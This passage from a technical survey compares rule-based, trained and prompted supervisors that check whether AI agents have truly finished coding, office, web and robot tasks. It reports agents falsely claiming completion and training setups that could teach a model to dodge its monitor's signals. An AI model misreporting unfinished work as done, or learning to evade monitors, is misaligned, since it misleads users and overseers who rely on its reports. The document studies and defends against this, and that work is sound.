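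The quotation problem also occurred in the study's own scoring program, which counts a step as carried out when the right code and order number appear in the reply. Workers sometimes cited both while refusing the step, and the program counted these refusals as completed steps. Discounting these citations raised success in the conversation-only condition from 41 to 58 percent on the projects with standard phrasing.

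### Failures that match no rule

A rule that checks actions can also miss a failure because the worker's actions look normal. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) added LivePlan, a rule-based monitor, to mini-SWE-agent. LivePlan compares the agent's sequence of actions with a fixed set of warning patterns, and a language model writes advice when one matches. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs in Python projects, the agent failed 152 tasks. In 35 of them (23 percent), no rule fired, so the agent received no guidance.

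Two experts read those 35 runs and found three kinds of error. Some agents changed the wrong part of the code, some changed the right part in the wrong way, and some fixed only part of the problem. In each case the agent could read files, edit code and run commands much as it would in a successful run.

The experiment concerns advice given during the work, not decisions about whether the work is finished, so 23 percent is not a false-accept rate. The rules may not have worked in the other 117 failures either, since those tasks failed despite the guidance. Wang and colleagues propose using a language model as the monitor instead, so they have an interest in showing that the rules are weak. But a supervisor that requires an edit before it accepts "done" would also miss the errors they describe.

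### Adding a trained detector and receipts

Regular expressions, or search patterns, can match more wordings than a fixed phrase. According to *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026), they still miss indirect phrasing, passive constructions and actions expressed as nouns. "You should see the $686 on your card shortly", "Your refund is on its way" and "The amount was credited" all imply that the agent has issued a refund, but a pattern built around "I have refunded" matches none of them.

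Maxwell's tool combines rules with a small trained classifier. It checks a reply before the user sees it:

1. It masks text that asserts nothing, such as negations, conditionals, quotations and blocks of code.
2. The classifier scores the remaining clauses for claims of a completed action. If it finds none, the reply passes.
3. If it finds a claim, the tool looks for a signed receipt of a successful tool call that matches the kind of action and any file, address or other target that the reply names.

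A separate program between the worker and its tools writes the receipts, so the worker can't forge them if it has no other way to reach the tools. The masks address the first three hard messages in the table above, and the classifier addresses paraphrases. Maxwell tested the parts on 250 replies, 122 of which made claims that the receipts didn't support.

| Version | Unsupported claims caught | False alarms on other replies |
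|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions with receipts | 30% | 4% |
| Trained detector without receipts | 98% | 27% |
| Trained detector with receipts | 97% | 10% |

The trained detector finds far more claims, while the receipts mostly reduce false alarms. On 60 further runs with live tools, the regular expressions caught none of the 26 unsupported claims. The full tool caught 25 but raised false alarms on 13 of the 34 other replies (38 percent). Seven of those 13 replies honestly reported a failed attempt, but the tool split them at the comma and misread them as claims of success.

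These results need independent confirmation because Maxwell built the tool, supplied or checked many of the labels, and wrote the regular expressions that the tool beat. Also, 100 of the 250 replies came from chats in which the model had no tools to call. Even a perfect detector would miss some failures if it relied on receipts. If a payment system reports success without paying, the receipt records that false report, and only a test of the result would reveal the error. A truthful claim about one edit also passes when the task required three.

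### Rules chosen from past runs

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to select rules, so people don't have to write every one by hand. The algorithm learns from past runs that researchers have labelled by whether someone should have intervened. It starts from a pool of simple yes-or-no conditions, such as "this tool call failed" and "the agent has taken this action before". A rule is satisfied when all its conditions are true, and the monitor fires when any rule is satisfied. The algorithm favours combinations that fire often in runs that need help and rarely in the rest, and it limits the number and length of the rules so that people can read them.

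A successful agent may also repeat a failing command once. The monitor therefore accumulates evidence before it intervenes. The evidence score *E* starts at 1, and at each step it is multiplied by

exp(*λX*) / (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀ exp(*λ*)).

Here *X* is 1 if the monitor fires and 0 if it doesn't, *p*₀ is a reference rate for firing in runs that need no help, and *λ* sets how strongly each step counts. The monitor intervenes when *E* reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the tolerated chance of a needless intervention.

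Suppose *p*₀ is 20 percent, exp(*λ*) is 4 and *α* is 10 percent, so the threshold is 10. Each step on which the monitor fires multiplies the score by 2.5, and each quiet step multiplies it by 0.625. Three firings in a row raise the score to 15.6 and trigger an intervention if the run has passed the earliest step at which the monitor may act. Two firings followed by a quiet step leave it at 3.9. If the monitor never has more than a 20 percent chance of firing on the next step of a healthy run, the run's score has at most a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 10.

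In practice the algorithm has to estimate the reference rate from past runs. Chen and colleagues prove bounds on the error rates that account for this estimation, but the bounds assume that new runs resemble the old ones. A new model or a changed set of tools could break that assumption.

They tested the method on SWE-bench Lite with Ministral 3 8B, a small model that rarely solves these tasks. Stopping runs early saved 34.5 percent of the tokens. The share of delivered results that were correct rose from 18.3 to 21.6 percent, and the false-positive rate was 13.6 percent. If false positives are successful runs that the monitor stopped, these percentages imply the following for every 120 runs:

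| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results delivered | 22 | 19 |
| Wrong results delivered | 98 | 69 |
| Runs stopped early | 0 | 32 |

The monitor stopped 30 percent of the failing runs and lost three correct results. That may be worthwhile if tokens are expensive or wrong results do harm, but nearly four in five delivered results were still wrong. The monitor can identify some runs that aren't worth continuing, but a supervisor would need other evidence to accept the rest. A word-frequency classifier also learns from past runs, but it adds up weights for many words instead of selecting a short list of readable conditions.

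### What rules offer in return

Rules are fast enough to run after every action with almost no delay. On Maxwell's workstation, the regular expressions took a median of 0.08 milliseconds per reply. The full tool took 18 milliseconds, and two language models used as judges took 76 and 81 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

Developers can also find out why a rule made a mistake. Maxwell traced six false alarms on live runs, besides the seven misread failure reports, to tool names missing from the supervisor's vocabulary, which a developer could add. The same input always produces the same verdict, so a developer can rerun a revised rule on old logs and see which decisions change. But rerunning an unchanged rule on the same input can't correct a mistake.

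A rule that blocks actions also works whether or not the worker follows instructions. On ten-step projects with standard phrasing, Zhang and colleagues found that enforcement raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 38 to 98 percent without step-by-step reasoning, and from 80 to 95 percent with it. Rules compiled from the airline policy in tau2-bench raised the same model's success rate from 39 to 54 percent when it ran without reasoning. Those rules made no difference to the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted the forbidden changes.

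How much the rule helps depends on how accurate its information is. Deliberately corrupting the status list with an average of 0.8 errors per project cut success from 98 to 72 percent, and a single false DONE entry could make a project fail. Enforcement also did harm on PM-Bench, where an agent has to recognise from free text when a planned action is due. With Qwen3.6-35B, a rule that enforced the matcher's judgement blocked about 22 choices per run, 17 of them correct, and the score fell from 63 to 55 percent.

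Blocking an action can lead the worker to make a false claim. In the project tests, the rule refused 86 of Qwen3.6-35B's attempts to record a step, and 70 of the replies still read as though the work had been done. The worker learned of the refusal only in the next turn. When the system reported the refusal in the same turn, none of 89 refused attempts left the user with a false report.

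## Supervisors that are trained or prompted

A developer who writes a rule must specify in advance what a finished task looks like. A trained supervisor learns this from labelled examples, while a prompted one is a general language model that follows a written description. Both can handle wording that a fixed list of phrases would not include. How well they judge depends on the source of their labels or instructions and on what they can read.

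### A referee for phone tasks

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *UINav*, trained small agents to operate Android phones, for example to search for something in an app. These agents could not declare a task done, because their set of actions did not include it. A second model, the referee, judged the state of the task after every step and chose one of four labels:

- SUCCESSFUL: the agent has completed the task.
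- FAILED: the agent has failed or has used up its steps.
- PENDING: the task is still under way.
- INFEASIBLE: the agent cannot carry out the task.

The developers trained the referee on the same human demonstrations as the agent. They did not have to collect separate data, because a demonstration shows both which buttons to press and what the screen looks like once a person has finished. The referee takes as input the user's request and the text, type and position of each element on the screen, and it keeps a memory of earlier steps. It has 430,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and took 2 to 5 milliseconds per decision on a phone, not counting the time to encode the text.

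The developers also used the referee to decide which demonstrations to collect next. When it marked a task as failed, a person demonstrated that task again and the developers retrained both models. In such a loop, a false accept can hide a task the agent still gets wrong, so it affects later versions of the agent as well as the current run. The UINav developers also recorded the referee's errors, and repeated the process until they found no more errors in either model.

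### Labels taken from the final outcome

Coding tasks offer a cheaper source of labels, because hidden tests show whether each run ended in success. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, used these results to train a monitor that stops runs likely to fail:

1. They let coding agents finish 4,867 tasks and tested each final patch.
2. They cut the runs into 61,315 windows. Each window contains the number of steps so far and the last three actions, with the output that followed each action.
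3. They labelled every window from a failed run ABORT. In successful runs, they labelled windows at the last two steps DELIVER and all earlier windows CONTINUE.
4. They fine-tuned language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict the label from the window.

During a new run, the monitor reads a window every three steps, starting at step 5. Its score is the probability it gives to ABORT, relative to the other two labels. The main version averages the scores of five models and stops the run if the average reaches a threshold. The monitor uses DELIVER only in training, so it never accepts a run as finished. Something else still has to check the worker's claim that it is done.

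The final outcome is a noisy label for an early step. Suppose two agents working on the same bug both open the right file and reproduce the error in their first five steps. One then writes a correct fix and the other a wrong one. Their windows at step 5 are almost identical, but one gets the label CONTINUE and the other ABORT. If 30 percent of the runs that look like this fail, the best score the monitor can give them is about 0.3. The score therefore predicts how such a run will end but does not show whether the agent has already made a mistake.

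The right label also depends on which agent continues the run, since a stronger agent might recover from the same position. Liang and colleagues note that their labels do not rule out recovery under a different continuation. They trained the monitor solely on runs by GPT models, and it transferred only partly to Claude. At step 8 on SWE-bench Verified, its AUROC was 0.627 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.578 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

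DELIVER has a different problem because coding agents often keep working long after their first correct patch, and the StopLoss labels would mark most of those later steps CONTINUE. A supervisor that used DELIVER to decide when to accept work could therefore learn to reject finished patches. Running the hidden tests on the patch at every step, as Cim and colleagues did, would give better labels for that decision.

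Training helped even though the labels were noisy. On Luna's runs on SWE-bench Verified, the untrained version of the main model had an AUROC of 0.491, no better than guessing, while the five trained models together reached 0.622. These figures compare windows from runs that had cost about the same so far, so the monitor could not score well just by recognising long runs.

Two examples show how the monitor can be wrong. In a run on the SymPy library, the agent reported that its local tests passed and it was ready to finish. The monitor's score never rose above 0.550, well below the threshold of 0.876, but the patch failed the hidden tests. In a run on scikit-learn, the agent repeatedly tried to recover a terminal that was echoing its keystrokes. The score reached 0.955, although the patch would have passed. The monitor seems to respond to visible trouble, so it may miss a wrong patch that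 the agent submits confidently.

### A judge with a written condition

A prompted judge needs no past runs to train on. VentureBeat's example of a condition for Claude Code's `/goal` command is "all tests in test/auth pass, and the lint step is clean". The command's evaluator, by default the small model Haiku, checks the condition each time the worker tries to stop. The worker continues until the evaluator judges that the condition is met. Claude Code then records this in the transcript and clears the goal. The evaluator has only two of the usual labels, CONTINUE and DONE, so it cannot send a doubtful case to a person.

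A second model does not by itself provide independent evidence. VentureBeat does not report whether the evaluator can open files or run commands. It does report that Anthropic advises naming one measurable end state in the condition, saying how Claude should prove it, and listing anything that must not change along the way. One suggested proof is that `npm test` exits with code 0. This advice suggests that the worker produces the proof and the evaluator reads it. Such an evaluator can catch a worker that never ran the tests, but it cannot run a test that the worker left out.

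The condition may also be too weak. VentureBeat describes a code migration in which the automated checks appeared to pass even though several pieces had never been compiled, and the problem took days to discover. An evaluator told only that the checks must pass could have applied that condition correctly and still accepted the migration. A better condition would also have required every piece to compile.

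Running the judge only when the worker tries to stop keeps the number of calls low, which matters because frequent checks by a large model can cost more than the work itself. Liang and colleagues asked six general-purpose models to estimate the chance of failure from the same windows that StopLoss reads. At full list prices, GPT-5.6 Sol's checks on 425 of Luna's runs cost $33.20, while the runs themselves cost $28.44. StopLoss's checks cost $0.44, and its AUROC was almost as high (0.622 against 0.633).

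A stronger judge may still be worth paying for when the work is expensive. On Sonnet's SWE-bench Verified runs, Claude Opus 5 reached an AUROC of 0.747, compared with 0.561 for StopLoss. But Opus's checks cost 45 percent as much as the runs and saved only 16 percent of the runs' cost, so the cost per solved task rose by about a third. On SWE-bench Pro, where tasks are more expensive, Opus lowered the cost per solved task by 26.5 percent.

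### What the judge gets to see

Robot agents often claim success when their own camera images show that they have failed. Bai and colleagues tested whether another model would notice these failures. They gave the judge, GPT-6 Astra in a fresh context, the instruction, a hint available to human operators, and the last images each agent received before it declared the task complete. The judge did not see the agent's reasoning, earlier actions or closing message.

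| Agent | False claims recognised | True claims confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.2% | 95.4% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 80.9% | 98.7% |

The second row is more surprising because the judge and the worker were the same model. In one episode, the agent had to build a chain of upright dominoes leading to a bell. It mentioned that a blue domino had fallen but still declared the task complete. The judge recognised from the images that the fallen domino broke the chain.

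A fresh context may have helped, but the judge also had an easier job. It only had to judge whether the task had succeeded, while the agent had to plan and control the robot as well. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

These results come from 23 of the benchmark's 30 tasks, and the judge would do worse on the full set. Bai and colleagues left out six tasks because the final images do not clearly show the outcome, such as whether the robot played the right tune, and the judge rejected many true completions of those tasks. They left out another because neither agent succeeded at it.

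Such a check would be useful on the tasks it can judge. If a quarter of Claude Code's claims were false, about 9 percent of the claims the judge accepted would still be false.

Images were much less useful on desktop tasks. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model a single screenshot and asked whether the screen violated expectations. The model's answers predicted failed tasks with an AUROC of 0.497, no better than guessing. This may be because the result of a desktop task is often in a file or setting that the screen does not show. The two studies also asked different questions, and a screen can look normal when the task is unfinished.

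A judge with tools can look for the evidence itself. Hao, He and colleagues (2026), in *INTERLOCK*, generated office tasks such as closing a payroll or scheduling staff training. The typical task has 17 source files and 30 success criteria that the worker never sees. Using a terminal, the judge reads the finished files, compares them with the originals, and can write and run scripts to recalculate figures. It accepts a run only if every required criterion passes and the run meets any separate quality threshold.

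In one training schedule, the list of classes matched the record of what had been published. But both omitted two of the six employees who needed training, and an instructor's credential would have expired before the class. A judge that only compared the two documents would have found no error. To find the missing employees, it would have had to work out from the source files who was due for training.

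### When accepted runs become training data

Hao and colleagues used the judge's verdicts to choose training data. They had each model attempt every task five times, then trained it on 8,957 of its own accepted runs. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in those runs. If the judge accepted an unfinished task, the model learns the mistake as correct work and may also learn to report unfinished work as complete.

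The researchers measured how the choice of judge affected the trained model. One judge could use the terminal, while the other used the same language model and criteria but read only a fixed text version of the files from before and after the run. Both judged the same pool of attempts by Qwen3.6-27B, and the researchers trained on each judge's accepted runs with the same settings. AutomationBench tests office automation, JobBench professional work and Harvey LAB legal work.

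| How Hao and colleagues chose the training runs | AutomationBench | JobBench Main | JobBench Easy | Harvey LAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 14.3 | 14.1 | 54.5 | 74.0 |
| Text-only judge | 13.2 | 15.1 | 56.5 | 75.3 |
| Judge with a terminal | 18.3 | 18.5 | 61.1 | 77.9 |

The terminal judge's selection gave better results on all four benchmarks, although this judge wrote only 11 percent more text per run. The text-only judge's selection left the model slightly worse at AutomationBench than before training. The table compares one trained model per judge, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

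The comparison does not count how many unfinished runs each judge accepted. It is plausible that the text-only judge accepted more of them and that these harmed the model. But that judge may instead have rejected correct runs that were hard to verify from text alone, leaving the model with easier examples. The benchmark scores also do not measure whether the trained models made more false claims of completion.

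The terminal judge made at least one false accept. In a payroll task, it passed all 29 criteria although the worker had applied a 19.5 percent tax rate when the rules required 22 percent. On a gross payment of $96, the employee would have received $77.28 instead of $74.88. A separate audit of the files found the error. Hao and colleagues do not say whether this run was used for training.

Both of the payroll attempts examined contained the same tax error. If a judge consistently misses an error that the worker consistently makes, collecting more accepted runs won't remove it from the training data. Random false accepts would produce more varied mistakes, which correct runs of the same tasks might partly offset.

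Hard tasks also raise the share of bad training examples. Suppose a judge accepts 95 percent of finished tasks and 10 percent of unfinished ones. If the worker finishes half its tasks, about 10 percent of the accepted runs are unfinished. If it finishes only a tenth, 49 percent are. A developer training a model on tasks it can barely do therefore needs an especially low false-accept rate.

Kumar and colleagues advise against ever training a monitored agent against its monitor, because the agent could learn to avoid the monitor's warning signals without doing better work. Training on accepted runs has a milder version of the same problem, because it favours whatever the judge accepts, including errors the judge cannot detect.

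### Setting a threshold on successful runs

A supervisor that produces a score needs a threshold. If the score is a reliable probability, the right threshold can be calculated from how harmful accepting a false "done" is compared with raising a false alarm. Most monitors' scores are not reliable probabilities, so developers often choose a tolerable rate of false alarms instead and use past runs to find the threshold that meets it.

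Liang and colleagues allowed StopLoss to stop 5 percent of successful runs. For GPT agents, they recorded the highest score reached in each of 90 successful runs and set the threshold just above the fifth-highest of these scores. The monitor would therefore have stopped at most four of the 90 runs, just under the 5 percent limit. They set a separate threshold for Claude Sonnet in the same way. The monitor behaved very differently on new tasks.

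| Benchmark and agent | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.8% | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% | 19.8% |

The 5 percent was a target on the calibration runs, not a guarantee. Luna's successful runs took a median of 16 steps on Pro, compared with 13 on Verified, which gave the monitor more chances to stop them by mistake. Liang and colleagues suggest this as one cause, along with a shift in the scores.

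StopLoss still lowered the cost per solved task by 24.2 percent for Luna on Pro, because total spending fell by about 45 percent while the number of solved tasks fell by 28 percent. An operator who needs the lost solutions would have to pay to produce them another way.

Kumar and colleagues add a statistical guarantee. Their monitor, CURA, watches an agent that carries out desktop tasks. It combines six signals at each step, including phrases such as "going in circles" in the agent's reasoning, the amount of text the agent writes, and screen changes that would be unusual in a successful run. The result is a step score *S*, which is higher when the step looks more like trouble. CURA adds up the evidence with the formula

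*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − 0.5).

The total starts at zero, and CURA raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold of 16.97. If *S* were 1.5 at every step, the total would grow by 1 per step and trigger the alarm at the 17th step. A few odd steps followed by normal ones have little effect, because the total falls when *S* is below 0.5.

To set the threshold, Kumar and colleagues split the successful runs into two groups. They used the first to learn what normal behaviour looks like and the second to count false alarms. They started with a very high threshold and lowered it in stages, testing each time whether the number of false alarms was low enough to rule out a true rate above the chosen bound. They stopped at the first threshold that failed the test and kept the one before it.

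Suppose the second group has 100 runs and the bound is 20 percent. A threshold that causes 13 false alarms passes, because a true rate of 20 percent would produce 13 or fewer only about 4.7 percent of the time. A threshold that causes 14 fails, because the corresponding probability is about 8 percent, above the 5 percent cutoff. The method gives 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate on similar successful runs will not exceed the bound.

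With a bound of 20 percent, CURA flagged 46 of the study's 290 successful runs (15.9 percent) in a replay that included runs used to set up the monitor. Across 200 repeated splits that held some successful runs back for testing, it flagged an average of 14.0 percent of the held-out runs. In this stricter test, CURA detected 56 percent of failures, compared with 47 percent for an alarm based only on the number of steps.

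The guarantee does not limit false accepts. An operator who treated every run without an alarm as finished would accept the other 44 percent of failures. Many of these runs ended quickly, with little repetition and a confident but incorrect claim of success. At the stricter bound of 10 percent, CURA detected 61 percent of failures in tasks involving several applications, but none in media-player or document tasks.

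A false alarm can also spoil finished work, depending on what follows it. In one test by Kumar and colleagues, an alarm triggered a rerun in which Claude Opus 5 advised the agent. The reruns fixed 23 of 70 failed tasks, but 8 of the 46 successful tasks that CURA had flagged failed when rerun. The net gain was 15 tasks, from 290 to 305 out of 361. Part of that gain may be due to chance, since the agent's results can vary between runs of the same task.

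The guarantee holds only while new runs resemble the calibration runs. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the model that plans the task with a stronger one, the false-alarm rate tripled. An operator who changes the model should therefore collect new successful runs and set the threshold again.

The same method could in principle guarantee a low false-accept rate if the operator calibrated it on failures, but it is difficult to collect enough of them. If the operator used all 71 of the study's failures, the monitor could miss no more than two of them to guarantee a false-accept rate of at most 10 percent. CURA missed 28, even with the more permissive of its thresholds. The guarantee would also require new failures to resemble the old ones, which is doubtful if developers have meanwhile fixed the errors that were easiest to detect.

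## Rule-based and learned supervisors compared on the same labels

An operator who has to choose between a rule, a trained classifier and a judge needs to see all of them scored on the same work. A fair comparison keeps four things the same:

- **Decision points.** Judging a closing message is a different task from deciding after every turn whether to go on.
- **Evidence.** A judge that can open the database has an advantage over a word list that sees one message, whatever their merits as supervisors.
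- **Labels.** All supervisors need the same ground truth, and none of them should have helped to write it.
- **Base rate.** Precision depends on the share of finished work, so that share has to be equal.

Training on thousands of labelled runs from a benchmark also gives a classifier information about that benchmark that a judge with only a prompt lacks. An operator who has such labels may as well use them, but an operator without them can infer little from the result.

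### Equal accuracy, unequal supervisors

Suppose 100 runs have ten decision points each, nine before the work is finished and one after. Of the 1,000 decisions, 100 should be DONE. An eager supervisor labels all 100 correctly but also makes 50 false accepts. A cautious supervisor labels only 50 of the 100 as DONE and makes no false accepts.

| | Eager | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Finished points labelled DONE | 100 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
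| Unfinished points labelled DONE | 50 of 900 | 0 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Precision of DONE | 67% | 100% |
| Recall of DONE | 100% | 50% |

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, does distinguish the two supervisors, but the eager one scores higher (0.80 against 0.67).

The eager supervisor wrongly accepts 5.6 percent of unfinished points. If its errors are independent, the share of runs that it ends too early is

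1 − (1 − 50/900)^9 ≈ 0.40.

The 50 false accepts could fall in as few as six runs if they cluster, or in 50 runs if no run has more than one. The same table of decisions is therefore consistent with anywhere from 6 to 50 percent of runs ending early.

The cautious supervisor never ends a run early. If its errors are independent from turn to turn, each run takes one extra turn on average. If it keeps missing the same finished runs, half the runs never end. You can't tell from scores on logged decisions which of these will happen, so a supervisor also has to be tested on live runs, where its first DONE ends the run.

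### A learned supervisor and its rule-based teacher

*RF-Agent* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested both rule-based and learned supervisors. The supervisors look for unusual radio signals with a receiver that can measure one frequency band at a time and only a few bands in total. A plain-language instruction sets the conditions, for example that two positive measurements must confirm an anomaly, or that the receiver must try again after a timeout. After each measurement, the supervisor picks one of four labels: SEARCH (look elsewhere), REFINE (look near a suspicious signal), GATHER (collect more evidence) or STOP. STOP corresponds to DONE, except that no worker claims to have finished, so the supervisor has to decide for itself whether the evidence is sufficient.

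A rule-based teacher, which knows the policy behind each instruction, supplies the correct label for every state. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared these supervisors with it:

- Three fixed policies ignore the instruction.
- A router uses word frequencies in the instruction to choose one of seven hand-written policies, which then picks the labels.
- A word-frequency classifier predicts each label directly from the instruction and the current state.
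- The language model Qwen3-8B learned from 20,000 of the teacher's decisions. The full RF-Agent version learned from 10,000 more, in which the same state appears with different instructions.

All the supervisors used the same receiver, signal detector and reporting program. The researchers first measured each supervisor's agreement with the teacher on 1,770 fixed cases. They then formed 4,340 pairs in which two instructions require different labels in the same state, and counted a pair as correct only if the supervisor labeled both correctly. Finally, they ran 1,560 full episodes and checked whether the supervisor had met the instruction's obligations and whether the final report was correct.

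| Supervisor | Agrees with teacher | Both right in a pair | Obligations met | Report correct | Obligations met and report correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Reference rule that follows the obligations only | 49.0% | 8.3% | 100% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| Fixed policy, balanced | 67.2% | 0% | 81.0% | 75.5% | 63.3% |
| Fixed policy, thorough | 63.3% | 0% | 85.4% | 77.9% | 66.9% |
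| Fixed policy, economical | 61.6% | 0% | 89.4% | 69.9% | 64.2% |
| Word-frequency router | 94.7% | 89.1% | 100% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 80.7% | 53.4% | 93.1% | 73.0% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, 20,000 examples | 66.6% | 24.0% | 86.4% | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| RF-Agent, 30,000 examples | 98.3% | 96.2% | 99.2% | 72.8% | 72.1% |

The router leads RF-Agent by 11 of 1,560 episodes in the last column, so the two are about equal. The extra training examples mattered, because without them the language model agreed with the teacher no more often than a fixed policy that never reads the instruction.

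Agreement with the teacher is a poor guide to whether a supervisor meets its obligations. The reference rule disagrees with the teacher about half the time but never breaks an obligation. One reason is that several labels are often acceptable. For example, an instruction to confirm a first positive result permits any further measurement, but the teacher names only one label. REFINE and GATHER make the receiver do the same thing in a given state, so choosing the "wrong" one only lowers agreement. Meeting the obligations also doesn't ensure a correct result. The reference rule took only 1.2 measurements per episode, compared with the teacher's 2.8, and often reported the wrong result.

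Labels generated by a rule also favour that rule. The teacher scores 100 percent on its own labels by construction, and a supervisor that makes a better decision than the teacher is marked wrong. Any supervisor built from the same policies shares much of the teacher's advantage. The router matched the teacher in all but 94 cases, which all came from a single rewording of one instruction. This suggests that the router's seven policies are the teacher's own.

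Despite its 99.2 percent score, RF-Agent sometimes stopped too early. All 13 of its violations in the full episodes were premature stops, and all occurred when it had been told to keep searching after a positive result. That situation arose with a further measurement still allowed in only 36 episodes, so it stopped too early in 36 percent of them. It did far worse with new requirements and a forced failure on the second measurement, failing to retry in all 132 episodes where it had to and could. In 122 of 198 episodes, it stopped before it had enough evidence to report that nothing was wrong. The word-based supervisors also had trouble with the new requirements. On the one new task where the paper directly compares all three, RF-Agent met its obligations in 65 percent of episodes, the classifier in 43 percent and the router in 33 percent.

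In a separate experiment that allowed at most three measurements, an even simpler rule, which always took all three and used no model, met its obligations and reported correctly in 65.2 percent of episodes. A newly trained version of the supervisor did so in 66.6 percent, and the difference is not distinguishable from zero.

### Word frequencies against judges

Advani's study of false success makes the strongest published case for using a simple classifier instead of a judge. The tau2-bench detectors read the closing message and learn from labelled runs which words and word pairs go with false claims of success. The judges read the whole run but had no training examples. The table gives each supervisor's AUROC for distinguishing false claims from finished tasks. Each judge's score is its best from five ways of presenting the run.

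| Supervisor | Tasks not seen in training | Trained on airline, tested on retail, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, linear model | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Word frequencies, boosted trees | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| DeBERTa, a small fine-tuned language model | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | No training |
| Judge, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | No training |
| Judge, o3-mini | 0.55 | No training |
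| Judge, GPT-4o | 0.55 | No training |
| Judge, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | No training |

The detectors are well ahead on new tasks in familiar domains. They lose most of their lead over Sonnet in a new domain, because a word list learned from flight changes is little help in judging shoe returns.

Advani attributes the judges' weakness to their trust in confident closing language. Three judges gave higher failure scores to failed runs that ended honestly than to failed runs that ended confidently, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The wording therefore sways them, but it can't be the whole explanation. When Advani removed the closing message, Sonnet rose only from 0.58 to 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. With everything the agent wrote removed, no judge scored above 0.61. Sonnet also stayed at 0.63 when the prompt listed the actions the task required.

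All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and most are older than the agents they judged, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Stronger models may be better judges.

The gap is wider on AppWorld, where the boosted trees scored 0.95 and the best judge scored 0.54. But every run in that comparison had failed, so neither score shows how well a method separates finished work from unfinished work. The boosted trees had to tell agents that wrote "success" from agents that wrote "fail", which a supervisor can find out by reading the status field. The judges had to say whether the agent completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" to every run with full confidence and scored 0.5.

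The tau2-bench labels have a subtler problem, because they depend on wording that the detectors also see. Advani found false claims by matching word patterns in the closing messages of failed runs, then trained detectors on closing messages. Every positive example therefore contains a phrase such as "has been" or "successfully", and those phrases are among the detector's strongest features. Successful runs weren't filtered this way, and some tasks correctly end in a refusal, which a detector can recognise as harmless from the wording alone.

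Advani checked for this by removing the 30 strongest features, which lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and by training on everything except the closing message, which still gave 0.92. These checks are only partly reassuring. The feature test let the same tasks appear in training and testing, and the second test probably did too, since 0.92 is far above the scores on unseen tasks. When tasks overlap in this way, a detector can do well by recognising the ones that agents tend to fail.

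### Checking the triage table

Advani's triage table shows how many false claims the boosted trees and the best judge catch when each flags a fixed share of runs for human review. About 7 percent of the runs given to the boosted trees contained false claims, compared with about 45 percent of those given to the judge. Converting each result into the share of finished tasks wrongly flagged removes the effect of this difference.

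| Share of runs flagged | Detector: false claims caught | Detector: finished tasks flagged | Judge: false claims caught | Judge: finished tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 1.5% | 6% | 4% |
| 10% | 72% | 5% | 13% | 8% |
| 20% | 89% | 15% | 25% | 16% |

After the correction, the detector still catches far more false claims than the judge and flags fewer finished tasks. The judge's one apparent advantage, its precision of 58 percent in the 10 percent row, depends on a set with many false claims. If only 7 percent of the claims were false, the judge's precision would be about 11 percent, compared with 50 percent for the detector.

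The detector's figures are still too good to expect on new tasks. Joining its three points into a curve gives an AUROC of about 0.91. The boosted trees averaged 0.83 on unseen tasks and reached 0.94 when training and test tasks overlapped, so the 72 percent probably describes tasks the detector had already seen.

### Rules and judges against expert labels

In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web agents on five benchmarks. They used the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning to decide whether each run had succeeded. When two experts labelled the same run, they agreed 89 percent of the time. The rules here are the benchmarks' own tests, written separately for each task, so they are much stronger than a keyword search.

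| Supervisor | Precision of "success" | Recall of "success" | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o with the text of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% | 75.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL with the text of the final page | 64.3% | 89.8% | 75.0 |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge design | 52.5% | 82.4% | 64.1 |

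None of the 12 judges had a precision above 69.8 percent. The rules missed 44 percent of the runs that the experts called successful. If the task is to make an offer on a second-hand phone and the agent finds a different but suitable listing, a rule that expects one particular listing will reject the run.

GPT-4o has a higher F1 score than the rules, but an operator might well prefer the rules. For every 100 finished tasks, the rules accept 56, along with 11 unfinished ones, while GPT-4o accepts 83, along with 36 unfinished ones. Switching to GPT-4o therefore adds 27 correct accepts and 25 false ones, which is worthwhile only if a false accept does at most 1.1 times as much harm as a false reject. If it does 20 times as much harm, the rules are much better.

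The ranking also depends on the kind of task. On AssistantBench, where agents search the open web, the rules had a precision of 25 percent and GPT-4o had 78 percent. On WorkArena's basic office tasks, the rules made no false accepts.

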